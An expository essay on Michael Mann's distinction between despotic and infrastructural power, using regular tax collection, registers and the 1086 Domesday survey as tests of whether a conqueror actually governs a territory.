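# Infrastructural power and regular revenue as tests of whether a conqueror governs

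## Two kinds of state power: command and reach

An army can conquer a country without governing it. It conquers by beating the defending forces and taking the places from which the old ruler gave orders. Governing means carrying out decisions, year after year, among people who mostly live far from those places. The difference may not be visible for some time after a victory. An observer may see that the old king is dead or in exile and that envoys from the provinces have promised loyalty to the new ruler, but still not know whether a farmer four days' ride away will do anything differently next year.

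Two further tests could show whether the new ruler governs. One is whether the state can act throughout its territory, a capacity that the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) named infrastructural power in *The autonomous power of the state*. The other is whether revenue comes in regularly from people and land that the ruler has listed. The tests overlap, since *State Power and Staying Power* (Slater and Fenner 2011), an article on why authoritarian regimes last, counts extracting revenues and registering citizens among four "infrastructural mechanisms" that stabilise such regimes. A tax that arrives every year from a known household on a known field is hard to fake, because somebody had to find the household, work out what it owed, go back for the money and send it on. But conquerors also receive payments for reasons that have little to do with government, and Mann's theory helps to distinguish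 those payments from ones that show the ruler governs.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann separated two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that the people at the top of a state can take without routine, institutionalized negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power, or "reach" for short, is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. One can gauge a ruler's despotic power by whose agreement the ruler needs before acting, and reach by how far across the territory and down through society the ruler's orders take effect.

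His illustration is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once, "provided the person is at hand". (In Lewis Carroll's book the line belongs to the Queen of Hearts.) Somebody out of her sight is much safer, because she has no ready means of getting at him. Rulers whose authority was in principle total had the same problem. The Chinese emperor, as Son of Heaven, "owned" the whole of China and could do what he liked with anyone in it. The Roman emperor faced formal limits only in the restricted business that the Senate nominally controlled. But both ruled states whose reach was weak by modern standards.

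Modern democracies reverse the pattern. An elected leader cannot openly kill an opponent or seize his property, and Mann observes that when anything like this does happen, people call it a coup or a revolution. Yet the state can assess and tax income and wealth at source without the consent of the taxpayer, his neighbours or his kin, which no state could do before about 1850. It can also retrieve a mass of information about everyone and enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its territory. In 1984, Mann thought that Westerners who complained about the state's growing power must have this kind of reach in mind, since their governments' despotic powers were, if anything, still shrinking.

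A state can be high or low in each kind of power independently, which gives four combinations. Mann calls these ideal types, simplified models that real states only approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: contemporary capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: the Akkadian, Egyptian, Assyrian, Persian and Roman empires | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

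A feudal ruler governs mostly through magnates, clergy and towns, who provide the machinery of government by contract and keep control of it. An imperial state has its own governing agents, but they can reach far into society only with help from other powerful groups. In a bureaucratic state, groups outside the state decide what it should do, and its machinery can enforce their decisions. In an authoritarian state, all significant power has to pass through the state's chain of command, and rival groups cannot escape its reach. Mann suspected that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did not fully fit this last type and had given up some reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

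He also acknowledged that the two kinds of power are connected in practice. A state with great reach makes more binding rules, so it is more likely to act despotically towards individuals and weak minorities, even if it has little power over the dominant groups.

A new conqueror normally starts in the imperial box. It has soldiers, it has appointed its own men, and nobody in the country can veto its orders, but it lacks the infrastructural power that would move it into the right-hand column. Kershaw, in *The Nazi State*, found the two-dimensional model useful but objected that it does not distinguish between types of "exceptional" state, his term for a modern capitalist state that rests on despotic power. The model has much the same problem with conquerors. On the day the capital falls, a raiding army that means to leave in the spring may sit in the same box as a dynasty that means to stay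 for three centuries, and only what they do later distinguishes them.

### What carries an order outwards

Reach depends largely on getting orders, and the means of enforcing them, from the centre to the place concerned. Mann lists four techniques that have helped. The first is a division of labour under central co-ordination. He illustrates it from the battlefield, where an army that organised its infantry, cavalry and artillery separately would normally beat one that mixed them up. The second, literacy, lets agents carry a message across the territory unchanged and lets the state keep written records of legal responsibilities. The third, coinage and standard weights and measures, allows people to exchange goods under the state's guarantee of value. The fourth, fast communication by road, ship or telegraph, shortens the time between a decision and its effect.

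None of the four techniques is specific to states, and writing is an example of one that spread beyond them. In Mesopotamia the first scribes worked in the temple storehouses of city-states, where they recorded who possessed what and who owed what to the community. These records were already a register, a written list that a ruler can use to work out what each person owes. For many centuries literacy stayed inside the state bureaucracy. By around the start of the first millennium BC, when alphabetic script and parchment became common, the main pioneers of writing were peasant traders, village priests and loose federations of trading peoples such as the Phoenicians and the Greeks. Their power came to rival that of the despotic empires. States have also borrowed techniques from other groups. The Soviet state's systems of accounting and surveillance resembled ones that capitalist firms had pioneered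 in the West.

A conqueror therefore often finds the clerks, coins and roads already in place, and a ruler who can use them saves generations of work. But the people who can read the old records and know the old measures are the conquered, who have their own interests.

Mann argues that states gain infrastructural power, or reach, when central organisation over a territory is useful to people who cannot supply it for themselves. They may want order, defence, roads and a reliable coinage, or somebody to move goods between regions with different harvests. Despotic power grows when those people cannot control the organisation once it exists. Conquest seems to reverse this sequence, because the conqueror starts with despotic power and must then either become useful or impose every decision by force. Mann, following the sociologist Talcott Parsons, thought that force alone soon loses its value.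 He saw a partial exception where labour is dense, as in irrigation works, plantations, mines and large construction projects. A centralised army can apply coercion routinely in these settings and even raise output, but it cannot do so in most farming.

### How far an army's control extends

Soldiers can go where no official has been, but Mann's account suggests that an army is only a limited substitute for administration. He distinguishes two ranges of military power, one much longer than the other. Near its troops, an army can control everyday behaviour. This takes so much organised force, so many supplies and so rich a local surplus that it works only in pockets and along communication routes, and Mann judged it relatively ineffective at penetrating peasant agriculture. Over a far wider area, the army can set broad limits on daily life but cannot supervise it. A distant community hands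 over tribute, performs a ritual of submission, lends some troops or at least refrains from rebellion, because refusal could bring a punitive expedition.

Tribute is a payment that a subject community or ruler owes to a superior, sometimes as a lump sum and sometimes as a levy on counted individuals. Mann puts the handing over of tribute in the wider zone. This matters when revenue is used as a test of government, because tribute by itself shows only that the threat of force extends as far as the people who pay it. If a conqueror demands and receives a thousand pounds of silver a year from a province two weeks' march away, the payment is good evidence that the province's leaders believe an expedition would follow a refusal. It is not evidence that the conqueror knows how many households the province contains or which of them paid. The leaders may have collected twice the sum and kept half,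 or collected nothing and taken the silver from a temple. Nor could the conqueror raise the demand on the richer farms by a tenth without knowing which farms those are. A levy on counted individuals is better evidence, provided that the conqueror's own people did the counting or can check it.

Mann credited the point about the longer military range to the China scholar Owen Lattimore, and thought it still held in the 1980s. In his view, the superpowers could install friendly regimes and destabilise hostile ones, but could not make those regimes follow instructions closely. His other modern example, the Falklands war of 1982, now looks less convincing. He wrote that Britain could defeat the Argentine regime, and do so again if necessary, but could not give the islands a political future, yet Britain was still administering them four decades later.

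In agrarian societies, food supply limited how far an army could march. Drawing on studies of Alexander the Great's army and of later military supply, Mann estimated that an army in the Near Eastern empires before Alexander could march at most about 60 to 75 miles without outside support. Alexander and the Romans may have extended this to nearly 100 miles. The limit stayed there until the eighteenth century, when a steep rise in European farm productivity made much wider operations possible. A circle with a radius of 75 miles covers about 17,700 square miles, roughly a third of England, and an army could reach its edge only if it did not need to march home. To go further, a commander had to split the campaign into stages or, far more often if he also wanted some political control, negotiate with local allies for supplies. An ambitious conqueror was therefore bargaining with local notables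 before he had much of an administration.

Seven years earlier Mann (1977), in *States, Ancient and Modern*, had collected figures showing that distance limited civilian life in the same way. A peasant in imperial Rome or China traded within the 4 or 5 miles over which he could reasonably carry his goods. Lattimore had calculated for China that animals hauling fodder overland would eat the whole load within 100 miles. The emperor Diocletian's edict on maximum prices implies that a 1,200-pound wagonload of wheat doubled in price over 300 miles. When famine struck Antioch, the second city of the Roman East, in 362–3, the emperor Julian and his army had to intervene to bring in grain from two districts only 50 and 100 miles away. A ruler who took taxes in grain had the same difficulty moving it, which helps to explain why coinage is on the list of techniques. The richest Roman provinces paid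 in money, and the government spent most of it in Italy and on the frontier armies.

Mann concluded from the limits on how far armies could march that all large agrarian societies were "territorially federal". Even the most pretentious despots ruled through local notables, and imperial rule was always much weaker than traditionally portrayed.

The 1977 article partly explains this by looking at the peasant's position. Landlords generally controlled the draught animals, mills and local irrigation that peasants needed in order to farm, so they could take part of the peasants' surplus in return. The emperor provided order, coinage and roads, which were real benefits but gave him no control over what happened in the field. He might make policy alone, but he depended on landlords to carry it out for as long as he needed taxes. Mann noted that cheap, successful warfare could free an emperor from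 relying on taxes for a while, since booty paid the bills, but he needed taxes to finance the war in the first place. He could send soldiers to collect taxes, but in the later Roman Empire this took so much of the regional reserves' effort that it severely weakened the defence against the barbarians.

A ruler who gains reach can lose it through the agents who provide it. Mann writes that these agents continually "disappear" into society and take the state's resources with them. Generals receive grants of land, officials keep the fruits of office, and taxes, coin and the skill of writing also pass from the state into private hands. By "private" Mann also means hidden. This can happen without a rebellion. Mann thought it gave agrarian empires a recurring cycle in which military centralisation led to fragmentation. Society did not always collapse in the second phase, because people often went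 on using what the despots had built. A conqueror's reach in the year after victory is therefore poor evidence of its reach thirty years later, and continuing revenue from lists that are kept up to date is better evidence.

Twelfth-century Europe shows how little reach a recognised state could have. Mann estimated that even the strongest states of the time absorbed less than 2% of national product, "if we could measure it", so the number is only a guess at the scale. These states called out decentralised levies of 10,000 to 20,000 men at most, sometimes for only 30 days, and regulated a small proportion of disputes. Mann also wrote that they could not tax regularly, which is too strong for England, where kings charged a land tax, the geld, from the tenth century to the twelfth. But his broader judgement that such states were marginal to the lives of most Europeans does not depend on the English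 case.

Over the following centuries, reach grew enormously while despotic power in western Europe stayed low, which is his best evidence that the two kinds of power can diverge. From the thirteenth century onward, armies that combined specialised infantry, cavalry and artillery needed a routine supply of men and money, and only territorial states could eventually provide it. Property owners also wanted military protection abroad and more elaborate law at home. European states gradually acquired regular taxation and permanent administrations. Several monarchs tried to use these to establish absolute rule, but in the long run they failed because the same changes had also strengthened the property owners.

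### How Mann revised the distinction

Replying to his critics in *An Anatomy of Power*, Mann (2006) said that he retained the pair of terms. In *Infrastructural Power Revisited*, Mann (2008) returned to the concept with references ranging from colonial India to Hitler's Germany. Soifer (2008), however, found three separate meanings in Mann's definitions in *State Infrastructural Power*, and warned against assuming that a state able to tax can also coerce. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026) argues for re-evaluating the whole concept.

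Mann changed his account substantially in the second volume of his history of power, *The Sources of Social Power* (1993). Schroeder's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann's sociology summarises the change as a contrast between despotic power "over" society and infrastructural power "through" it. In 1984 Mann had written mostly about the state penetrating society from the centre, although he already accepted that a state with great reach might be a mere instrument of groups outside it. By 1993 he argued that during the nineteenth century the state reached further into society, while groups in society also reached into the state and shaped what it did. He called the resulting state "polymorphous" because it had taken on so many functions for so many groups that it no longer served a single regime with a single purpose. He also cautioned that states are less distinct from the rest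 of social life than the usual opposition of state and society suggests.

Conquerors may not welcome the influence that infrastructural power gives subjects over the state. A ruler who opens a tax office in every district also gives people there a place to bring petitions, dispute assessments or seek jobs for relatives. Modern reach seems to expose rulers to some pressure from the people they govern, and a conqueror who refuses this may have to settle for the older kind of reach, which works through local notables.

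The 1993 volume also complicates the use of tax totals. By Schroeder's account, the money and men that Western states put into war peaked at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, and the state then shrank relative to society over the nineteenth century even as its scope and infrastructural power increased. A state could thus take a smaller share of what people produced and still become more involved in their lives. The share of output a ruler takes doesn't show how many people the ruler can reliably collect anything from. A conqueror that strips a rich capital and its surrounding farms may take a large share while having no dealings with most of the country.

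## How a count of people or land becomes regular revenue

A ruler who wants to collect revenue every year from most of a country, not only from a rich capital, needs officials to do a series of routine jobs in order. They count people or land, enter the results in a register, assess what each entry owes and demand it. They then collect the payment, carry it to the treasury, account for it, pursue arrears and update the register before the next round. If they do one job badly, revenue falls, and the ruler often cannot tell which job was responsible.

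### From the count to the demand

The ruler must first decide what to count, and the best choice is something people cannot easily hide. For *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) assembled yearly data on armed groups in 650 locations in eastern Congo. Coltan, a mineral used in electronics, is bulky and so hard to hide. When its price jumped from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000, armed groups settled at the mines and taxed their output. Gold is easy to conceal, so when its price rose later in the decade, the groups moved into the villages where miners' families lived. There they sold work permits, introduced poll taxes and built small administrations to collect them.

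Collecting a poll tax takes far more knowledge than collecting a toll at a mine. The NDC-R, an armed group, had 2,377 combatants and administrators in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. Its fiscal agency took a census in each village, collected the tax monthly, carried out audits and enlisted the village chiefs.

Almost every ruler who counts people needs intermediaries like those chiefs, who may have good reasons to mislead the counters. The political scientist James Scott points out in *Seeing Like a State* that early modern states mostly taxed whole communities. Local officials therefore gained by understating the population and the cultivated land, and by exaggerating storm damage. Households can also leave before the counters arrive.

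A count becomes a register when a clerk ties each entry to a person or plot that a different official could find again. This requires stable names and common units, but old measures varied from place to place. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Land could be even harder to record. A household in a Russian village might farm ten to fifteen scattered strips, which the village reshuffled as families grew or shrank. When the tsar's reformers tried to turn such strips into single farms, some peasants registered the change but kept ploughing the old strips, so the register was wrong from the start.

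To assess a tax, officials must judge what each entry in the count can bear. Monson (2007), in *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome*, describes how this worked under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled Egypt until Rome annexed it in 30 BC. At planting time a scribe set a rate based on the quality of the land and the state of the Nile flood. He charged nothing that year on unproductive land, so farmers had a reason to bribe him. A ruler can avoid such judgements by taxing something visible, but people respond to that too. After France began to tax doors and windows in the 1790s, peasants built houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century.

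The demand specifies how much the payer must hand over, when and to whom. In southern Egypt the scribe gave the farmer a written statement of the wheat the farmer would owe after the harvest. Without such a statement, a collector can name a higher figure and keep the difference. The statement can protect the farmer only if somebody in the village can read it.

### From the collection to the next register

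A collector needs to know who has already paid, and needs some force in reserve. Even then, much of an assessed tax may go unpaid. In seventeenth-century France, communities often paid nothing towards the *taille*, the main direct land tax, and none paid more than a third of its assessment, according to research by James Collins that Scott cites. The crown made up the shortfall with forced loans and the sale of offices. It also billeted troops on communities, often ruining them.

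Transporting the revenue takes carts, guards and storehouses, and grain can rot or disappear on the way. The ruler then needs a clerk who does not answer to the collector to compare what was demanded with what arrived, because the simplest way to embezzle is to pocket a payment and record the household as a defaulter.

Officials pursuing arrears have to distinguish people who cannot pay from those who will not, and from those who did pay but whose money vanished. They ruin farms if they press people who cannot pay, and they teach taxpayers to wait if they excuse people who can. After Ptolemy V put down a twenty-year revolt in southern Egypt, he cancelled unpaid harvest taxes. This may have been sensible, but it also meant giving up on much of the process of turning a count into revenue for those years.

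Finally, somebody has to keep updating the register, because owners die, heirs divide fields and canals change course. Scott compares a cadastral map, which shows each plot in a register of land, to a still photograph of a river's current. If the register is not updated, officials end up demanding money from dead owners or their neighbours. In AD 68 the Roman prefect of Egypt tried to stop officials from applying old high rates to public land and told them to inspect it every year. The emperor Hadrian issued a similar order in 117, which suggests that many officials had not complied.

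### Reading a revenue total

A simple identity helps to separate the places where money goes missing. It is a reading aid, not a historical finding about any state:

Revenue at the centre = number liable × share registered × rate × share collected × share passed on

Suppose that a province has 100,000 liable households and its register lists 60% of them. The rate is one coin per household, collectors obtain 85% of what they demand, and 50% of that gets to the treasury:

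100,000 × 60% × 1 coin × 85% × 50% = 25,500 coins

Suppose a neighbouring ruler has no register but receives a lump sum of 25,500 coins a year from a local prince. Both rulers receive the same amount, but their reach differs. The neighbour can be confident only of finding the prince, whereas the ruler with the register can send an official to any of 60,000 listed households, and last year took a coin from 51,000 of them.

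The ruler with the register also has more ways to raise money than the neighbour, who can only ask the prince for more and threaten him. Halving the losses between collector and treasury would bring in 38,250 coins without taking more from any household. Listing the missing 40,000 households would bring in 42,500, if they paid as readily as the rest.

In real cases, the factors affect one another. A higher rate may drive households into hiding, which lowers the share registered. Theft accounts for only part of the half that never reaches the treasury, since collectors need pay and carts cost money. The ruler also doesn't know that 60% of households are registered, because the clerks have 60,000 names but no count of the households missing from the list.

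Steady revenue can hide a loss of reach. If the register fell out of date until it covered only half the households, and the ruler raised the rate to 1.2 coins, the treasury would still receive 25,500 coins, but from 8,500 fewer households.

### Plunder, tribute, farmed tax and direct tax

Conquerors take wealth in several ways, and the same chest of silver is evidence of different things depending on how it was raised.

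| Form | What the ruler needs to know | What a payment shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plunder | Where the valuables are | Soldiers got there once |
| Lump-sum tribute | Which leader can raise the sum | The leader thought paying was better than refusing |
| Farmed tax | What contractors will bid for the right to collect | A contractor expected to collect more than he paid |
| Direct tax | Who owes what, and who has paid | The ruler's officials found the payers and sent the money on |

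Farmed tax is the hardest of these to interpret. In the Roman Republic, private contractors bid at public auctions for the right to collect taxes, paid the state in advance and bore any shortfall, so the treasury could have its money before anyone had visited a farm. The contractors might know the province very well, but the state did not automatically gain that knowledge.

A tax's name alone does not show where it belongs in the table. Communities or nobles handed over the money for Russia's "soul tax", although the name suggests a direct levy on individuals. Tribute also does not automatically become direct taxation over time. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) explains that a ruler who governs through autonomous local elites gets little immediate benefit from a census. Such a ruler can take a lump sum for generations without building a register.

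Any of these payments is better evidence that a conqueror governs if it is regular. A regular tax has a known date and rate, falls on everybody in a stated class, and does not require a new expedition each time. People pay because they expect an official to notice if they don't, even if they live beyond the short range within which, on Mann's account, troops can supervise daily life. A prince's annual lump sum also has a known date and amount, but the prince is the only payer the conqueror can see.

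Rulers can also stop collecting revenue regularly but still call what they take a tax. After Julius Caesar's murder in 44 BC, his assassins Cassius and Brutus supposedly levied ten years of taxes on the province of Asia in a single year, and Mark Antony later took another nine years' worth. Both levies were closer to plunder than to taxation.

A known tax rate changes what taxpayers do. Private landowners in Ptolemaic Egypt generally owed between four and eight artabas of wheat per aroura, out of a normal harvest that historians assume was about ten. (An artaba was roughly 39 litres and an aroura just over a quarter of a hectare.) Officials could raise the charge if the land improved. Under Roman rule the usual charge was a flat one artaba per aroura, and land sold for five to fifteen times as much as under the Ptolemies, depending on how one converts the Ptolemaic bronze coinage. Monson's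 sample is small and is not adjusted for land quality. The tax also fell when it became fixed, so we cannot tell from the prices how much of the gain came from predictability.

### Scott on legibility

In Scott's account, rulers build registers to remedy their ignorance. He calls the premodern state "partially blind" because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, land, whereabouts or even identity. It lacked legibility, the ability to observe people, land and output from the centre without relying on local informants. Such a state cannot match its demands to what people can pay, so it alternates between taking too little and taking so much that people flee or revolt. Over time, states tried to make society more legible by promoting permanent surnames, standard measures and individual ownership of land, and by drawing cadastral maps that linked each plot to a named taxpayer.

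One can object that Scott reverses cause and effect. A state that can send surveyors into every village already has much of the power the survey is supposed to give it, and a weaker state will fail to complete the survey however much it wants the information. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, proposed a land survey of all France, but the aristocracy and clergy stopped him in 1679.

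Scott accepts most of this. He writes that societies can block, subvert and overturn the categories that a state imposes, and that surveys came earlier where a strong state faced a weakly organised society. Conquerors often mapped their colonies before their own country. After Cromwell's conquest of Ireland, William Petty directed a survey of its land, buildings, people and cattle, long before England had anything comparable. But information still helps a state that already has some power. vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, combined cross-national statistics with histories of Argentina and Chile and found that a state's ability to gather information contributed to its ability to tax. So a completed survey is good evidence that a conqueror overcame local opposition at least once, but only later revenue can show whether anybody then used the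 survey.

### Levi on bargaining and costs

Legibility does not explain why a ruler taxes one group and spares another that is equally visible. The political scientist Margaret Levi addressed this question in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her model, rulers try to maximise revenue within limits set by their bargaining power, transaction costs and discount rate. Transaction costs are what it takes to assess taxes and check that taxpayers and collectors comply. The discount rate is how much less a ruler values a coin next year than a coin today.

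Rome's treatment of Italy illustrates the bargaining. In 167 BC the Republic suspended direct taxes on Italian land, leaving the provinces to pay most of the taxes. Italians supplied the army's recruits, and crowds in the capital could riot, while the provincials were scattered and could not easily resist together. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* draws on Levi to predict more generally that rulers who depend heavily on taxpayers have to bargain with them and provide more public goods. The model can also apply where the ruler is not a despot, and *A predatory democracy?* uses it for classical Athens, where politicians bargained with the poor majority. A conqueror's pattern of tax exemptions therefore shows which of the conquered had something the ruler needed.

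Monson doubts the part of the theory in which Levi explains Roman tax farming by transaction costs, which rose as Rome expanded into large and unfamiliar territories. Levi conceded that the contractors may have raised these costs as much as they lowered them. The early emperors also relied less on contractors, even though they governed a vast territory with a small bureaucracy.

Monson argues that the discount rate, which is also in Levi's model, is the better explanation. Leaders of the late Republic held office briefly and feared their rivals, so they wanted money quickly, while emperors could wait. The emperor Tiberius is said to have told a governor who sent too much revenue that he wanted his sheep "sheared, not flayed". Monson tested this explanation on Egypt, where the later Ptolemies faced a major revolt or civil war at least once a generation. The Romans, who were more secure there,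 replaced the heavy harvest tax on private land with the flat charge.

The evidence fits, but it covers only one country before and after one conquest. The last datable receipts for the harvest tax come from AD 14, more than forty years after the annexation, so if the new rulers felt secure, they were slow to act on it.

### Olson on bandits who stay

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) bases its theory of how governments begin on the ruler's time horizon. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. If he settles down and keeps other thieves out, he does better by taking only a share each year, since people produce more when they can keep the rest. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily and suppressed roving bandits. Most people in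 his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

A stationary bandit also has a reason to pay for order and other public goods. If he takes a third of all income in tax, he gains by spending more on them as long as each extra coin raises national income by more than three coins. Whether he gains by protecting property depends on how long he expects to stay. If a mill is worth 100 coins and yields 10 coins a year in tax, a ruler who plans to stay for thirty years gains more by sparing it, while one who expects to be gone by spring gains more by seizing it. Olson concluded that a ruler of any title becomes a roving bandit again when he has no reason to care about future output.

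In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) disputed the optimistic part of this account. In their model, a state that taxes for its rulers' own ends can leave both output and popular welfare lower than banditry or anarchy would. The state provides the public goods that raise revenue, but higher taxes can outweigh the benefit to the population. They reached similarly pessimistic conclusions about a long-lived king in an earlier version of the model (Moselle and Polak, 1997).

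Data from Congo partly support Olson. Sánchez de la Sierra found that households were better off under a stationary bandit from a local militia or the Congolese army, but not under one from an external armed group. The second result counts against applying the theory to conquerors, who are usually outsiders. Olson's claim about time horizons does not depend on the subjects being better off, and it has better support.

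In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) studied the FDLR, an armed group of Rwandan origin with weak ties to the Congolese population. Before 2009 the group controlled most villages in the chiefdom of Basile and ran a fiscal administration in 83% of the sampled villages there. It took about $500 a year from each village in poll tax and about $83 by pillage. Then an operation by 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove the group into a nearby forest, where it could still raid the villages but could no longer count on taxing them. Its pillaging rose by 350% in the villages it had taxed and did not change in the rest of the sample.

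Pillage had been rare to begin with, and the test covers 18 formerly taxed villages in a single chiefdom. The researchers concluded that neither retaliation nor fighting with the army could explain the result. If they are right, a ruler who stops taxing a district and starts pillaging it probably expects to lose it, even if the same soldiers who collected the tax do the pillaging.

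## The Domesday survey of 1086 as a test of Norman control

William of Normandy defeated the English at Hastings in October 1066 and became king that Christmas. Nearly twenty years later he ordered a survey of almost the whole kingdom, and his officials were collecting a heavy land tax in the same months. Working papers from both the survey and the tax survive for the south-west of England, so historians can compare the two across the same five shires.

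The papers make up a manuscript called Exon Domesday, after the Latin name of Exeter, where it has been since the Middle Ages. It covers Wiltshire, Dorset, Somerset, Devon and Cornwall, but about a third of its contents are lost. Stephen Baxter used it to reconstruct the whole survey in *How and why was Domesday made?* He then extended the argument in *Making Domesday*, written with Julia Crick and C. P. Lewis. Lewis (2025) describes the book as a study of "intelligent government deployed by an aggressive and ambitious regime".

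### From Gloucester to Salisbury

William launched the survey at a midwinter assembly in Gloucester in 1085. King Cnut IV of Denmark had been planning to invade, and William had shipped a large army over from France to oppose him. Baxter thinks the king's clerks had probably been planning a survey for years and that the invasion threat gave them their opportunity. It made William think hard about his resources, and it meant that he and all his important landholders were in England at the same time.

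The organisers divided the kingdom into seven circuits, each made up of several neighbouring shires, and sent two sets of commissioners round each one. The first set, who could be local lords and officials, produced a draft. The second set were supposed to be strangers to the shires they visited. Robert, bishop of Hereford, wrote at the time that their job was to find fault with the first survey and report the guilty to the king. We know the names of four men who checked the circuit along the Welsh border. Between them they held manors in 24 shires, but only two manors in that circuit, both held by the same man.

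The commissioners had to complete a questionnaire for every manor, the estate from which a lord drew his income. They asked what it was called, who had held it under King Edward (who died in January 1066), who held it now, and how many hides it contained. A hide was the unit on which the king charged the land tax, or geld, and it measured liability more than area. They also asked about ploughs, villagers, slaves, free men, woodland, meadow, pasture, mills and fisheries, what had been added to the manor or taken away, and what it was worth. They wanted answers for three dates: Edward's reign, the time of William's grant, and the present. Finally, they asked whether the manor could yield more than it did.

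Officials first copied the names, holders and assessments of manors from existing geld lists, which were arranged by hundred, a district within a shire. The landholders then supplied the farming details. Baxter imagines each baron (his word for anyone who held land directly from the king) arriving with his men and their documents or tally sticks, and going from desk to desk until the scribes had entered all his manors. A baron who failed to account for a manor could lose it.

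The second commissioners took this draft to special meetings of the shire courts. The sheriff, the barons and their Frenchmen had to swear to the facts, as did the priest, the reeve and six villagers from every village. Domesday Book lists more than 5,000 villages, so if everyone came, tens of thousands of people took part. The lists of jurors that survive for a few areas generally contain equal numbers of Englishmen and Frenchmen. Most of the testimony concerned who held a piece of land and whether anyone had taken some of it. The commissioners usually recorded disputes without settling them, but at Werrington in Devon they took a manor from the abbot of Tavistock because English jurors said it had not belonged to his abbey when King Edward died.

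The survey's hearings are better evidence of the Crown's reach than the clerical work, because the commissioners checked the barons' answers with people who lived on the land. We can't tell, though, how many villagers dared to contradict their lord.

A team of about twenty scribes then rearranged the south-western material under the names of the landholders, probably at Winchester, and others added up totals. Miles Crispin, for example, had 15 manors in Wiltshire, with a little over 70 hides, worth £59 10s. a year. On 1 August 1086 William met his councillors at Salisbury, together with all the landholders "of any account" in England, and they swore to be loyal to him against all other men. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle* stresses that they did so whichever lord they already served. It does not connect the oath with the survey, but Baxter follows the historian James Holt in seeing the oath as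 the survey's climax. Either way, William dealt directly with substantial tenants whom he would normally have commanded through their lords.

One scribe then condensed the returns into Great Domesday Book. He had not reached Essex, Norfolk and Suffolk when William died in September 1087, which is probably why those shires have a separate and more detailed volume. The University of Oxford's *Who wrote the Domesday Book?* (2025) reports that the *Making Domesday* team believes the scribe was Gerard, William's last chancellor.

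Baxter's timetable is partly calculated. He estimates that the first draft for the south-west took 282 days of writing, which twelve scribes could have finished in under a month, and he allows three weeks for travel. As he says, this shows only that they could have met an Easter deadline. The date of the rearranged returns is more certain. William gave a bishop two manors and ordered another bishop to amend the returns accordingly, and Baxter shows from the manuscript that the returns existed before the Salisbury meeting. So the count, the check and the rearrangement took about seven months.

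### What each record was for

Baxter argues that the organisers wanted several records from the start, because the king had several kinds of income and each required information arranged in a different order.

| Record | Arrangement | Use, on Baxter's account |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Shire, hundred, village | Comparing each manor's tax assessment with its resources, so that the king could reassess it |
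| Lists of contested land | Varied by circuit | Recovering royal property and settling disputes, for a fee |
| Returns and totals for each baron | Landholder | Securing the baron's title, and telling the king what to charge his heir |
| Domesday Book | Shire, then landholder | Managing royal estates and taking over a baron's lands as soon as he died |
| Geld accounts, from the tax collection | Hundred | Finding and collecting unpaid tax |

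Historians have disagreed about the purpose of the survey for more than a century. J. H. Round argued in the 1890s that William wanted to reform the geld, whose assessments were full of anomalies. F. W. Maitland went further and called Domesday Book "a tax book, a geld book". V. H. Galbraith replied in 1942 that the book would have been almost useless to a tax collector, who needs to see all the land in a hundred together, because it lists that land under separate landholders. He concluded that William wanted it to manage his own estates and his rights over his barons. Galbraith also held that the south-western commissioners had arranged their material by landholder from the beginning, so no general geographical draft had ever existed for a tax reformer to use.

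Baxter checked this last claim. If the scribes had worked through booklets hundred by hundred, the manors listed under each landholder should still fall into clusters from the same hundred. He found that 93% of the entries in Domesday Book do, and about 90% of those in Exon. This is very good evidence that a geographical draft existed everywhere, which removes one of the main supports for Galbraith's argument. It does not prove that anyone meant to use the draft to reassess the tax.

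Two other theories still connect Domesday with the tax. Sally Harvey thinks that the number of "ploughlands" in most entries was a proposed new tax base. Cohen (2018), in *Danegeld*, a history of the land tax, found no direct evidence for this. In the south-west a ploughland looks like a genuine estimate of arable land, while in Northamptonshire it looks like an artificial figure derived from some older assessment. David Roffe separates the survey, which he connects with tax and military service, from the book, which he dates to about 1089, after a revolt against William's son William II. But, as *What was Domesday Book for?* points out, clerks were already arranging the returns by landholder in the Conqueror's lifetime. Great Domesday Book also mentions the younger William in only one entry, which includes an accusation that he plundered, and this would be strange in a book made for him.

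Cohen wrote his thesis under Baxter's supervision, but his view is closer to Galbraith's. He argues that the treasury already knew how many hides each hundred contained, but needed the survey to learn what each estate was worth. William claimed to be the source of all landholding in England, which let him charge an heir for his inheritance, sell the right to marry a widow, or keep the income of a bishopric until he appointed a new bishop. To set a price, he had to know the value of the land.

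The oldest surviving annual roll of royal revenue, the pipe roll of 1129–30, fits this view. In Baxter's analysis, royal estates produced 37% of the money paid in, the king's rights as lord 33%, and the geld only 11%. But the roll records what was profitable for William's youngest son four decades after the survey, and the geld had been three times as heavy in 1086, so I would not use the roll to rule out a planned reassessment.

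Whether the survey was meant for charging heirs or for reassessing the geld matters for measuring the king's reach. Charging heirs required him to deal with a few hundred great families, while reassessing the geld would have changed what subtenants and villagers paid all over the country.

### What the geld accounts measure

The geld accounts give a closer view of the taxpayers. The online edition of Exon Domesday describes them as the earliest surviving documents from the English treasury. They record a tax of 6 shillings (72 pence) a hide, which Baxter dates to 1085–6. Cohen thinks this date is likely but not certain, since some historians prefer the previous year.

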